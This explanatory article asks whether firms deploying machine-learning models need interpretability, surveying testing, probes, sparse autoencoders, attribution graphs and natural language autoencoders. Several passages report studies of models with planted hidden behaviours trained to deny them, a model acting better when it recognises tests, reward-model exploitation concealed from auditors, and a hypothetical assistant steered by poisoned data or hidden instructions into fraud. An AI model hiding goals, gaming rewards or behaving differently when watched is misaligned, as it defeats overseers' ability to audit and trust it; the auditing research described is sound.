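# Do businesses that use machine learning models have reason to understand how they work inside?

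## What a business can know about a model it uses

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of default, using numbers fitted to past examples. Banks use such models to price credit, hospitals use them to read images, and many other companies use them to answer customers and write code. The most capable models are neural networks, some with hundreds of billions of fitted numbers. A business that acts on a network's outputs can measure how often they are right, but it is much harder to find out how the network produces them. Researchers call the attempt to do so interpretability. It takes money and skilled staff, and a business that only uses the outputs may reasonably doubt that it needs it.

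In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule. If a bank's program rejects applicants under eighteen, somebody typed that condition and an auditor can find the line. A neural network's rules come from training instead. Its makers choose a structure (layers of simple arithmetic joined by adjustable numbers called weights), training data and a measure of error. A training program then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that people need only design this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Anthropic, which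 develops the Claude models, says of large language models on its research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". An engineer who reads every number in the file of weights will learn almost nothing about why the network turned down a particular loan.

A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it and acts on its outputs. A bank that fits its own credit model is both. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* makes nearly the same distinction, but calls the developer a "provider". So does a Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027, which covers automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. A firm that trains nothing can also become a developer if it deliberately changes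 a system in a way that materially alters its intended use, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Under the Colorado law, developers will have to tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data went into it and what its known limits are, but they won't have to provide the weights or other internals.

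### Four ways to know a model

Behavioural testing means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. A hospital does this when it runs a cancer detector on a thousand old scans with known diagnoses and counts the misses. Often that is enough. Economists at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, writing in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019), give the case of a model that controls the temperature of an office, where the occupants care whether the rooms are warm and hardly at all about the mechanism. They add that doctors prescribe some very successful drugs whose action no scientist can fully explain, on the strength of rigorous trials. The weakness of testing is that it finds only what the test inputs bring out. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, imagines a set of photographs in which the only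 orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it may label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on images held back for testing, because those come from the same set. (A tester who thought to include a pumpkin would catch the fault at once.)

A post-hoc explanation identifies, after a model has produced an output, which inputs influenced it. Shapley values, which divide a score among the input variables, are one type. The FCA economists describe a model that predicts which mortgage borrowers will fall into arrears by combining the results of many decision trees. It predicted well, but nobody could follow how it reached its predictions. They therefore used a second algorithm to estimate which factors had driven each prediction, then built a simpler model from the results to show why some mortgages rank as risky. The original model continued to make the predictions.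 The economists caution that such explanations may be only indicative. Lipton gives a reason for this caution with images, where a map of the pixels that mattered most can change a great deal when a single pixel moves.

Interpretable-by-design models don't need the second algorithm, because they are simple enough for a person to read how each input affects the output. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for training credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, such as the number of late payments, and converts the total into a probability. The weights still have to be read with care. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. A linear model with thousands of inputs is also no easier to grasp as a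 whole than a small neural network. The FCA economists expect simpler models to be somewhat less accurate in many settings. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, that simplicity and accuracy need not conflict when the whole process of building a model is considered. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between datasets.

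Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs from its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Amodei describes an example in which Anthropic's researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of activations for "Dallas" set off one for "Texas", which together with "capital" set off "Austin". "Texas" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, so a list of influential input words would not have revealed this step. Sometimes the mechanism is one that people would not have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised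 the method only in retrospect. For larger models, the usual tools include sparse autoencoders and probes, which pick out meaningful patterns in the activations.

Lipton's main argument is that people use the one word "interpretability" for the last three of these, and want it for largely unrelated reasons. Some writers want grounds for trust, while others want clues to cause and effect, assurance that a model will work in conditions unlike its training data, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on fairness. In his account, a test score captures none of these aims. When somebody demands an interpretation on top of a good score, it is useful to ask what else they want.

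If trust in a model means confidence that it performs well, then high enough accuracy justifies that trust and interpretability adds nothing. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and explains nothing, next to a physician who errs 15% of the time and explains everything, and they expect most people to hesitate over the tool. The FCA economists lean the other way, suggesting that it may be unwise to give up even a little accuracy for an explanation when a patient is critically ill. The economists have the stronger argument if the 2% error rate will hold for the next patient. Hesitation makes sense as a doubt about whether it will, since the tool may have been trained and tested on only a narrow range of patients. Resolving that doubt requires evidence about how the tool performs on unfamiliar patients, which an explanation of one diagnosis may not supply.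 A lender that owes a refused applicant a reason has a different need, because it must explain that particular decision.

### What access allows

How many of these methods a business can use depends on its access to the model. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, where the customer sends text and receives text. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that some services also return the probability of the output, but commercial services do not expose the model's activations, according to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). The customer can therefore use only behavioural testing and post-hoc methods that work by varying the input and observing the output.

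Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights can be downloaded by the public, can read and change its activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They gave it the opening words "The truth is the" and set three of its internal units to a high value, which made the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". This takes only a few lines of code. The hardware is a bigger obstacle, since a model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of specialised memory to run. Understanding activations is also much harder than reading them.

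A developer also has the training data, which does not come with downloaded weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a response from OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public, and searches all 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of that data for word-for-word matches. The search takes about four and a half seconds on average. When the model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the documents that contain the phrase and judge the source. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. The same method would work for any model, but only someone with its full training data could use it. Outsiders seldom have that data for leading commercial models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even third-party evaluators rarely, if ever,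 receive training data or access to internals.

Researchers label these positions black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define grey-box differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a partial view of the internals, such as some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to what a deployer normally holds, namely logs, prompts, reference documents and records of the system's actions, with no view of the internals. A business that sees "grey-box" in a contract should check which meaning applies.

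Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial advisory firm deploys another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks the assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the store of documents the assistant consults, a malicious instruction hidden in its input, an update to the model, or a weak check on the transaction tool. The developer can examine the weights and the training data. An outside regulator sees only outputs, so it has to rely on a stand-in model and can be much less confident in its conclusions. The firm cannot inspect the model, but it can search its logs and documents and replay the parts of the system it controls. The corrupted document, the hidden instruction and the weak check would all leave traces in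 material the firm already holds, so it can investigate these causes before it needs to ask what happened inside the model.

### What inspection is worth

Looking inside a model pays if

p × L × r + s + c > k

where p is the chance in a given year of a serious fault that existing tests miss, L is what such a fault would cost, and r is the share of such faults that inspection would find in time. The operating savings that inspection brings are s, the legal penalties it avoids are c, and k is its cost. If a firm gets its view inside by switching to a simpler model, any accuracy it loses belongs in k.

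The first term follows a standard calculation in computer security. *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, gives the example of an imaginary company that suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an expected loss of €75,000. Software that blocks 80% of them saves €60,000 and costs €25,000, so the company should buy it.

Serious model faults are rarer and more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a missed fault (p) is 5%, the loss from one (L) is $20 million, and the share inspection would catch (r) is 20%. The expected yearly loss from missed faults is then $1 million, and inspection would prevent $200,000 of it. If inspection costs $500,000 a year, savings or avoided penalties would have to cover the remaining $300,000. Without those, inspection would have to catch half of all missed faults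 to break even.

The company with the virus problem could count its attacks, but a firm that has never had a serious model failure has to guess p and L, and the result can depend entirely on those guesses. ENISA reprints an example from the security writer Bruce Schneier, in which an embarrassing incident that would cost $20 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year justifies spending $2,000 a year. That budget falls to $1,000 if the finance director thinks the cost is $10 million, or rises to $20,000 if a vendor produces an analysis that puts the odds at 1 in 1,000. ENISA advises organisations to rely on their own incident records over a vendor's study. This is sound advice, but few deployers can have long records of this kind yet.

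Another difficulty with the share r is that the firm could spend the same $500,000 on more behavioural testing. In the invented example, if the extra tests caught 15% of the faults, inspection would catch only five percentage points more, worth $50,000 a year. If they caught 30%, inspection would be the worse purchase unless s or c made up the difference.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for finding a model's hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and trained them further not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses named the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, which have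 a second model write many varied prompts, raised that to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activations raised the success rate on some versions and lowered it on others, and overall none matched the best prompting tools. For example, the agent found one version's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which reads activations, and 15 with varied prompting.

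Researchers planted these faults by narrow retraining, and such faults may leave clearer traces inside a model than ones that arise on their own. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On the versions that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. The figures are little guide to r for a credit model or a scan reader, but a deployer that has a quote for inspection has good reason to get one for more varied tests too.

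## How much researchers can explain about large language models

Researchers can now label many individual patterns in a large language model's activations, trace a short computation from the prompt to the next word, and translate a set of activations into a rough English description, but they cannot explain a whole model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as finer control. In early 2025, they wrote that the field was still far from meeting that standard.

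By one account, reverse engineering an engine or a neural network takes three steps: breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals. A network doesn't divide into parts as obviously as an engine does, and much of the research since 2023 has been a debate about what its parts are.

### Why one neuron can mean several things

The neuron is the natural unit to study. It takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. The result is called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. A language model repeats this process for every token of its text, in dozens of layers with thousands of neurons each. To learn what one neuron does, a researcher runs many texts or pictures through the network and looks at what makes the neuron fire most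 strongly.

Individual neurons often baffled researchers. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret, and Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes two results from 2023. Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a small model out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

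The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning concepts to combinations of neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. It could represent "cat" by firing only neuron A, "car" by firing only neuron B, and "jazz" by firing both. Neuron A then fires for cats and for jazz, which are unrelated, so anyone who studies that neuron alone will be puzzled. This encoding causes few errors as long as cats and cars rarely appear together. When they do, both neurons fire, and the network can't distinguish the pair from jazz.

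Real language models have far more room than small test models for superposition, which means storing concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons, because any one passage involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. If language models do store concepts this way, the combinations are the parts worth naming, and researchers have no ready-made list of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

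A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover that list. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let h be the activations at one point in the model for one token. The autoencoder encodes them as a longer list of numbers, z, and then decodes z into an approximation of the original, ĥ:

z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + d

E and D are tables of weights, b and d are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

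‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the total activity in z, and λ sets its strength. Minimising their sum leaves almost all entries of z at zero and uses a few to rebuild h. If the non-zero entries for some token are 4, 2 and 1, then ĥ is four times one column of D, plus two times another, plus a third, plus the constants. Researchers call each entry of z a feature and hope that each stands for one recognisable thing.

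The list of features has to be long. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 768 numbers in its internal state h, and an autoencoder 32 times as wide has 24,576 features. Training does not label them, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a name. The training penalty on active features also distorts the result, because making every active feature a little weaker than it should be reduces the penalty. Later designs therefore limit the number of active features in other ways.

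In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and extracted more than 30 million features. One was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in English, in another language or in a photograph. When the researchers forced that feature to a high value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the output and was more than a coincidence in the data. But Amodei has estimated that a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be a small fraction of the total.

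Researchers have since found several problems. The features have unpredictable gaps, so a missing feature does not show that the model lacks the concept. Autoencoders can also score well on the usual aggregate measures when researchers train them on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports critics' objection that the method rewrites a layer's activations without showing how the layer produces them. It lists the features at one point in the model. Anthropic has continued to develop the tool, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

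### Following one computation

To get from an inventory to a mechanism, researchers have to find out how features act on one another. An attribution graph is a diagram of this for a single output on a single prompt. Its points are the input tokens, the active features in each layer and the candidate next words. An arrow from feature s to feature t carries the number

a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is how strongly it feeds t on this prompt. The researchers delete the weak arrows, group features that seem to do the same job, and read what is left. Then they go back to the model, suppress or boost the features that seem important, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

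In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In one test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although a language model produces one token at a time, the graph suggested that this one found possible rhymes before it started the second line, rather than when it reached the end. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" fed features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

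Researchers later used a graph of a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to trace an error that a business might meet. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to use a calculator tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, so the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Its reply drew on both numbers, but 491 had the stronger effect. Someone reading a log of the conversation could see that the model had not given the tool's answer, but not that both numbers had influenced the reply.

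Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight, as in the cases above, on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Some of the model's activity falls outside the named features and appears in the graph as unexplained error. The 2025 graphs also took as given which earlier words the model attended to, without explaining why. Both omissions matter most on long prompts, where much of the model's work is finding the relevant passage.

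### Probes, and DeepMind's change of course

A business may not need the mechanism if all it wants is a warning. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. They collect texts with and without the property, record the activations h for each, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. (The function σ squeezes any number into that range.) This is logistic regression, the method that FICO uses on credit data, with activations in place of late payments. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited their probes to k neurons at a time and varied k, to see whether a model keeps a given piece of information in one neuron or spreads it over many.

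A probe starts from a concept that someone has already chosen, so it cannot find a problem that nobody thought of. It also detects correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that the model may not use the pattern a probe finds. They also warn that the probe's training examples must be chosen carefully. If every fraudulent message in the examples is short, the probe may learn to detect short messages.

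Researchers at Google DeepMind expected sparse autoencoders to help with exactly this weakness. A probe that used only a few named features, they reasoned, would have less chance to latch on to accidents of the training data, so it should hold up better on unfamiliar text. In March 2025 they reported a test on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, where ordinary probes on the raw activations did better than probes on autoencoder features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published at about the start of December 2025, concedes that the prediction by and large seems to have been false. It reports similarly poor results when the team used the features to make a model forget chosen knowledge. The features did prove useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for. (Results also vary with the task: Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, uses probes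 on autoencoder features to filter personal data.)

The team's larger lesson was about how it had measured progress. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how well they rebuilt the activations for a given number of active features. That score improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a lower error would let anyone do. The team decided to stop aiming for complete reverse engineering and to tie each project to a "proxy task", a test with a measurable result that bears on a real safety problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something new only when they fail.

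*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its leading example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to being under test and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without a full account of how the model recognises a test. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, notes that this simple adjustment worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with Rob Wiblin earlier in 2025, he had already given up hoping for full reverse engineering and hoped instead for partial understanding, supplemented by other safeguards.

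One researcher objected to the change in a reply to the post, arguing that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would prove useful, and that requiring researchers to show how their work will have an impact steers them away from the most important discoveries. Another said the ambitious programme's failure had been foreseeable for years. The DeepMind team says that partial understanding has already been useful and that full reverse engineering still looks far out of reach, though it does not claim that it is impossible. The pragmatic position is more relevant to a business deploying a model, which also has a particular fault in mind and a budget for finding it. But one of the largest groups in the field has stopped working towards the kind of explanation a customer might imagine when a vendor offers "interpretability".

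### Descriptions in plain English

Probes answer one question at a time, and somebody has to interpret the features of an autoencoder. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, produces sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study, with different jobs. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector h and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce h again. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original, that is, for minimising

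‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V(h) is the description and R turns it back into numbers. The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of what was in it.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so two copies of a language model could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced the risk by first training the verbalizer on readable examples. They used another model to generate plain-English guesses about what a language model would be processing at random points where passages were cut off. In early runs without this step, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers then checked the descriptions for a code by reordering their points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the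 information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers measured quality by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The score rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 after the initial training on examples to between 0.6 and 0.8 by the end, which still leaves 20% to 40% of the variation unrecovered. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where the researchers knew what the activations ought to contain, though on one of them the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so although the tests show that training improves the descriptions, they don't show whether a user learns more from them than from reading the prompt.

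Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the couplet about the carrot and found "rabbit" in the description at the line break. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time and some of the lines were strange. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction showed that the model would be rewarded for an even one, and the model gave even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model became much more likely to give an odd number as asked. This edit did not contain the new answer, so it must have altered something the answer depends on. However, the setup is fragile, and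 the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

The most serious limitation is that the descriptions contain made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. These rules of thumb apply to claims that a reader can check against the text, but the interesting claims are about what the model is computing, which a reader cannot check this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not call even an implausible description false. If the verbalizer describes dogs when the passage is a recipe, the description is probably wrong, but the testers cannot rule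 out that the model was representing dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 took a conversation to be a test. Nobody can observe whether it did, so they checked the signs indirectly. As expected, the signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and rarer when the test was more realistic. The descriptions mentioned testing in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 test sets. On seven of those ten, the model had never mentioned a test in its own words. The researchers conclude that the measure can be used to compare situations, but not to estimate the probability that the model recognised a test.

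They also tried the method on a model with a planted fault. In training, a language model often learns from scores given by a second model, called a reward model. Researchers had taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit 47 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the cause. According to a summary by Noqta, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in under 3% without it. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, which is consistent with their uneven results in *AuditBench*. But the new method did not significantly increase the number of quirks the agent found, and when the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the quirks, searching alone worked well. The method's advantage was greatest for an investigator who had access to the model's activations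 but not its training data, as is usually the case for someone who downloads an open-weight model.

Describing activations in prose takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen Nvidia H100 processors. Anthropic has released trained versions for several open models, so others can skip that step, but each activation still requires about 500 tokens of description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced a method that needs less computation, called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce, and averages this over many texts. The lens uses this average to list the concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given moment.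 Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text spoil the average, and improved the lens by mostly discarding them. A list of words gives less detail than a paragraph of description, but it also leaves less room for made-up details.

### The argument over readable neurons

All of these tools are based on the assumption that the neurons themselves are too tangled to read. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an essay that this assumption had been a mistake, but offered the argument as a working hypothesis. Part of the essay reinterprets the old evidence. Under the new interpretation, the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements,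 keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, have one main job. A neuron can fire in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction counts as a pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated turn out to be extensions of an old one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and on what counts as one job.

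The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss started at 2.0, this rise would reduce the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. So the model depends mostly on its strongest activations, which are the easiest to describe.

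AI agents then wrote a description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron detects. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

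Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both on a question about password-cracking software, for John the Ripper, and on one about the Gospels, for the evangelist. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron would look like a clear case of polysemanticity. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a simple fact involves more than one readable part.

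The critics mostly accept that many neurons are readable but dispute what that implies. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's count left out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that processes every token. Including those neurons raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. The researchers also tested 23 open models to find the share of neurons each must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

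That result is compatible with Goodfire's, because each of the 286,000 neurons may have a clear job even if a person with a correct label for every one would still not know how they produce the next token together. But it is evidence against the idea that readable neurons will make larger models easy to understand. Some neurons may also seem to have clear jobs because of how the model sorts tokens. inneratom-ai found that in two mixture-of-experts models, neurons look selective largely because the router sends them a narrow range of tokens, but it has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire tested. *The Expert Strikes Back* proposes taking advantage of this sorting by interpreting whole experts instead of neurons. It finds that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

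Another objection concerns the texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation shows its value in unfamiliar situations, and asks for results on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and on malicious prompts meant to defeat its safeguards. The request is reasonable because the 2.9% figure is an average. A mechanism that matters in one conversation in a million, which is the kind an auditor would care about, could be discarded along with the weak activations and leave the average almost unchanged.

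The sharpest critics question how much researchers have achieved. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things, just as a person can know nine in ten words of a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

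Readable neurons would have one clear practical advantage, since they come with the model and need no second network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. These neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on examples. DeepMind found the same with sparse autoencoders. A deployer that has examples of what it wants to detect will usually do better to train a classifier.

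### From one word to a long task

The methods work best on small questions. Researchers can often say what a feature or neuron represents and confirm it by changing its value. When a prompt suits the methods, they can also trace the few steps that lead the model to produce one word, as in the couplet and rigged calculator examples. Either kind of finding could be stated in a sentence and tested in an afternoon.

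A deployer's questions tend to be larger. It may want to know why an assistant gives worse advice to some customers, or why an agent deleted a directory after working for hours on the company's code. An attribution graph covers a single output token, and an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, in addition to reading files and tool output. Suppose an explanation needed a satisfying graph for each of just ten decisive steps, and each attempt had a one-in-four chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of explaining all ten steps would be about one in a million. The true odds are surely better, because the steps are not really independent and the tools have improved since 2025, but the chance of a complete explanation still falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

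Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that using natural language autoencoders to describe every token becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. At 500 tokens per description, a transcript of that length would yield five million tokens of commentary, some of it invented, on a single layer of the model. An investigator therefore has to choose which passages to examine, and must already have some idea of where the problem is. Each description also covers only what the activations contain at one point, not the procedure the model follows from one point to the next.

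Probes are fast enough to monitor a long run, because each check is a weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed. A company could run one on every step an agent takes and raise an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. An alarm would mean that the activations resemble those from earlier examples of, say, deception. Somebody would still have to read the log to find out what the agent had done, and in most cases nobody could yet explain why from the model's internals.

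## Two medical models: pneumonia risk and breast screening

Hospitals had to choose between readable models and more accurate ones long before language models existed. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain that decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and apply a newer kind of model to the same data.

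The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored well above logistic regression, 0.86 to 0.77.

### How asthma came to look protective

The project also tested a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, though doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

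The danger came from what doctors would do with the prediction. A model trained on these records estimates

P(death | patient's details, usual care)

but a doctor who is thinking of sending someone home needs to know

P(death | patient's details, care at home)

The two numbers may be close for many patients, but they are far apart for patients with asthma. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. The model predicts 5%, which is correct for the records it learned from, and ranks these patients below the average risk of about 11%. A doctor who followed the ranking would send them home, without the intensive care that had kept their death rate at 5%.

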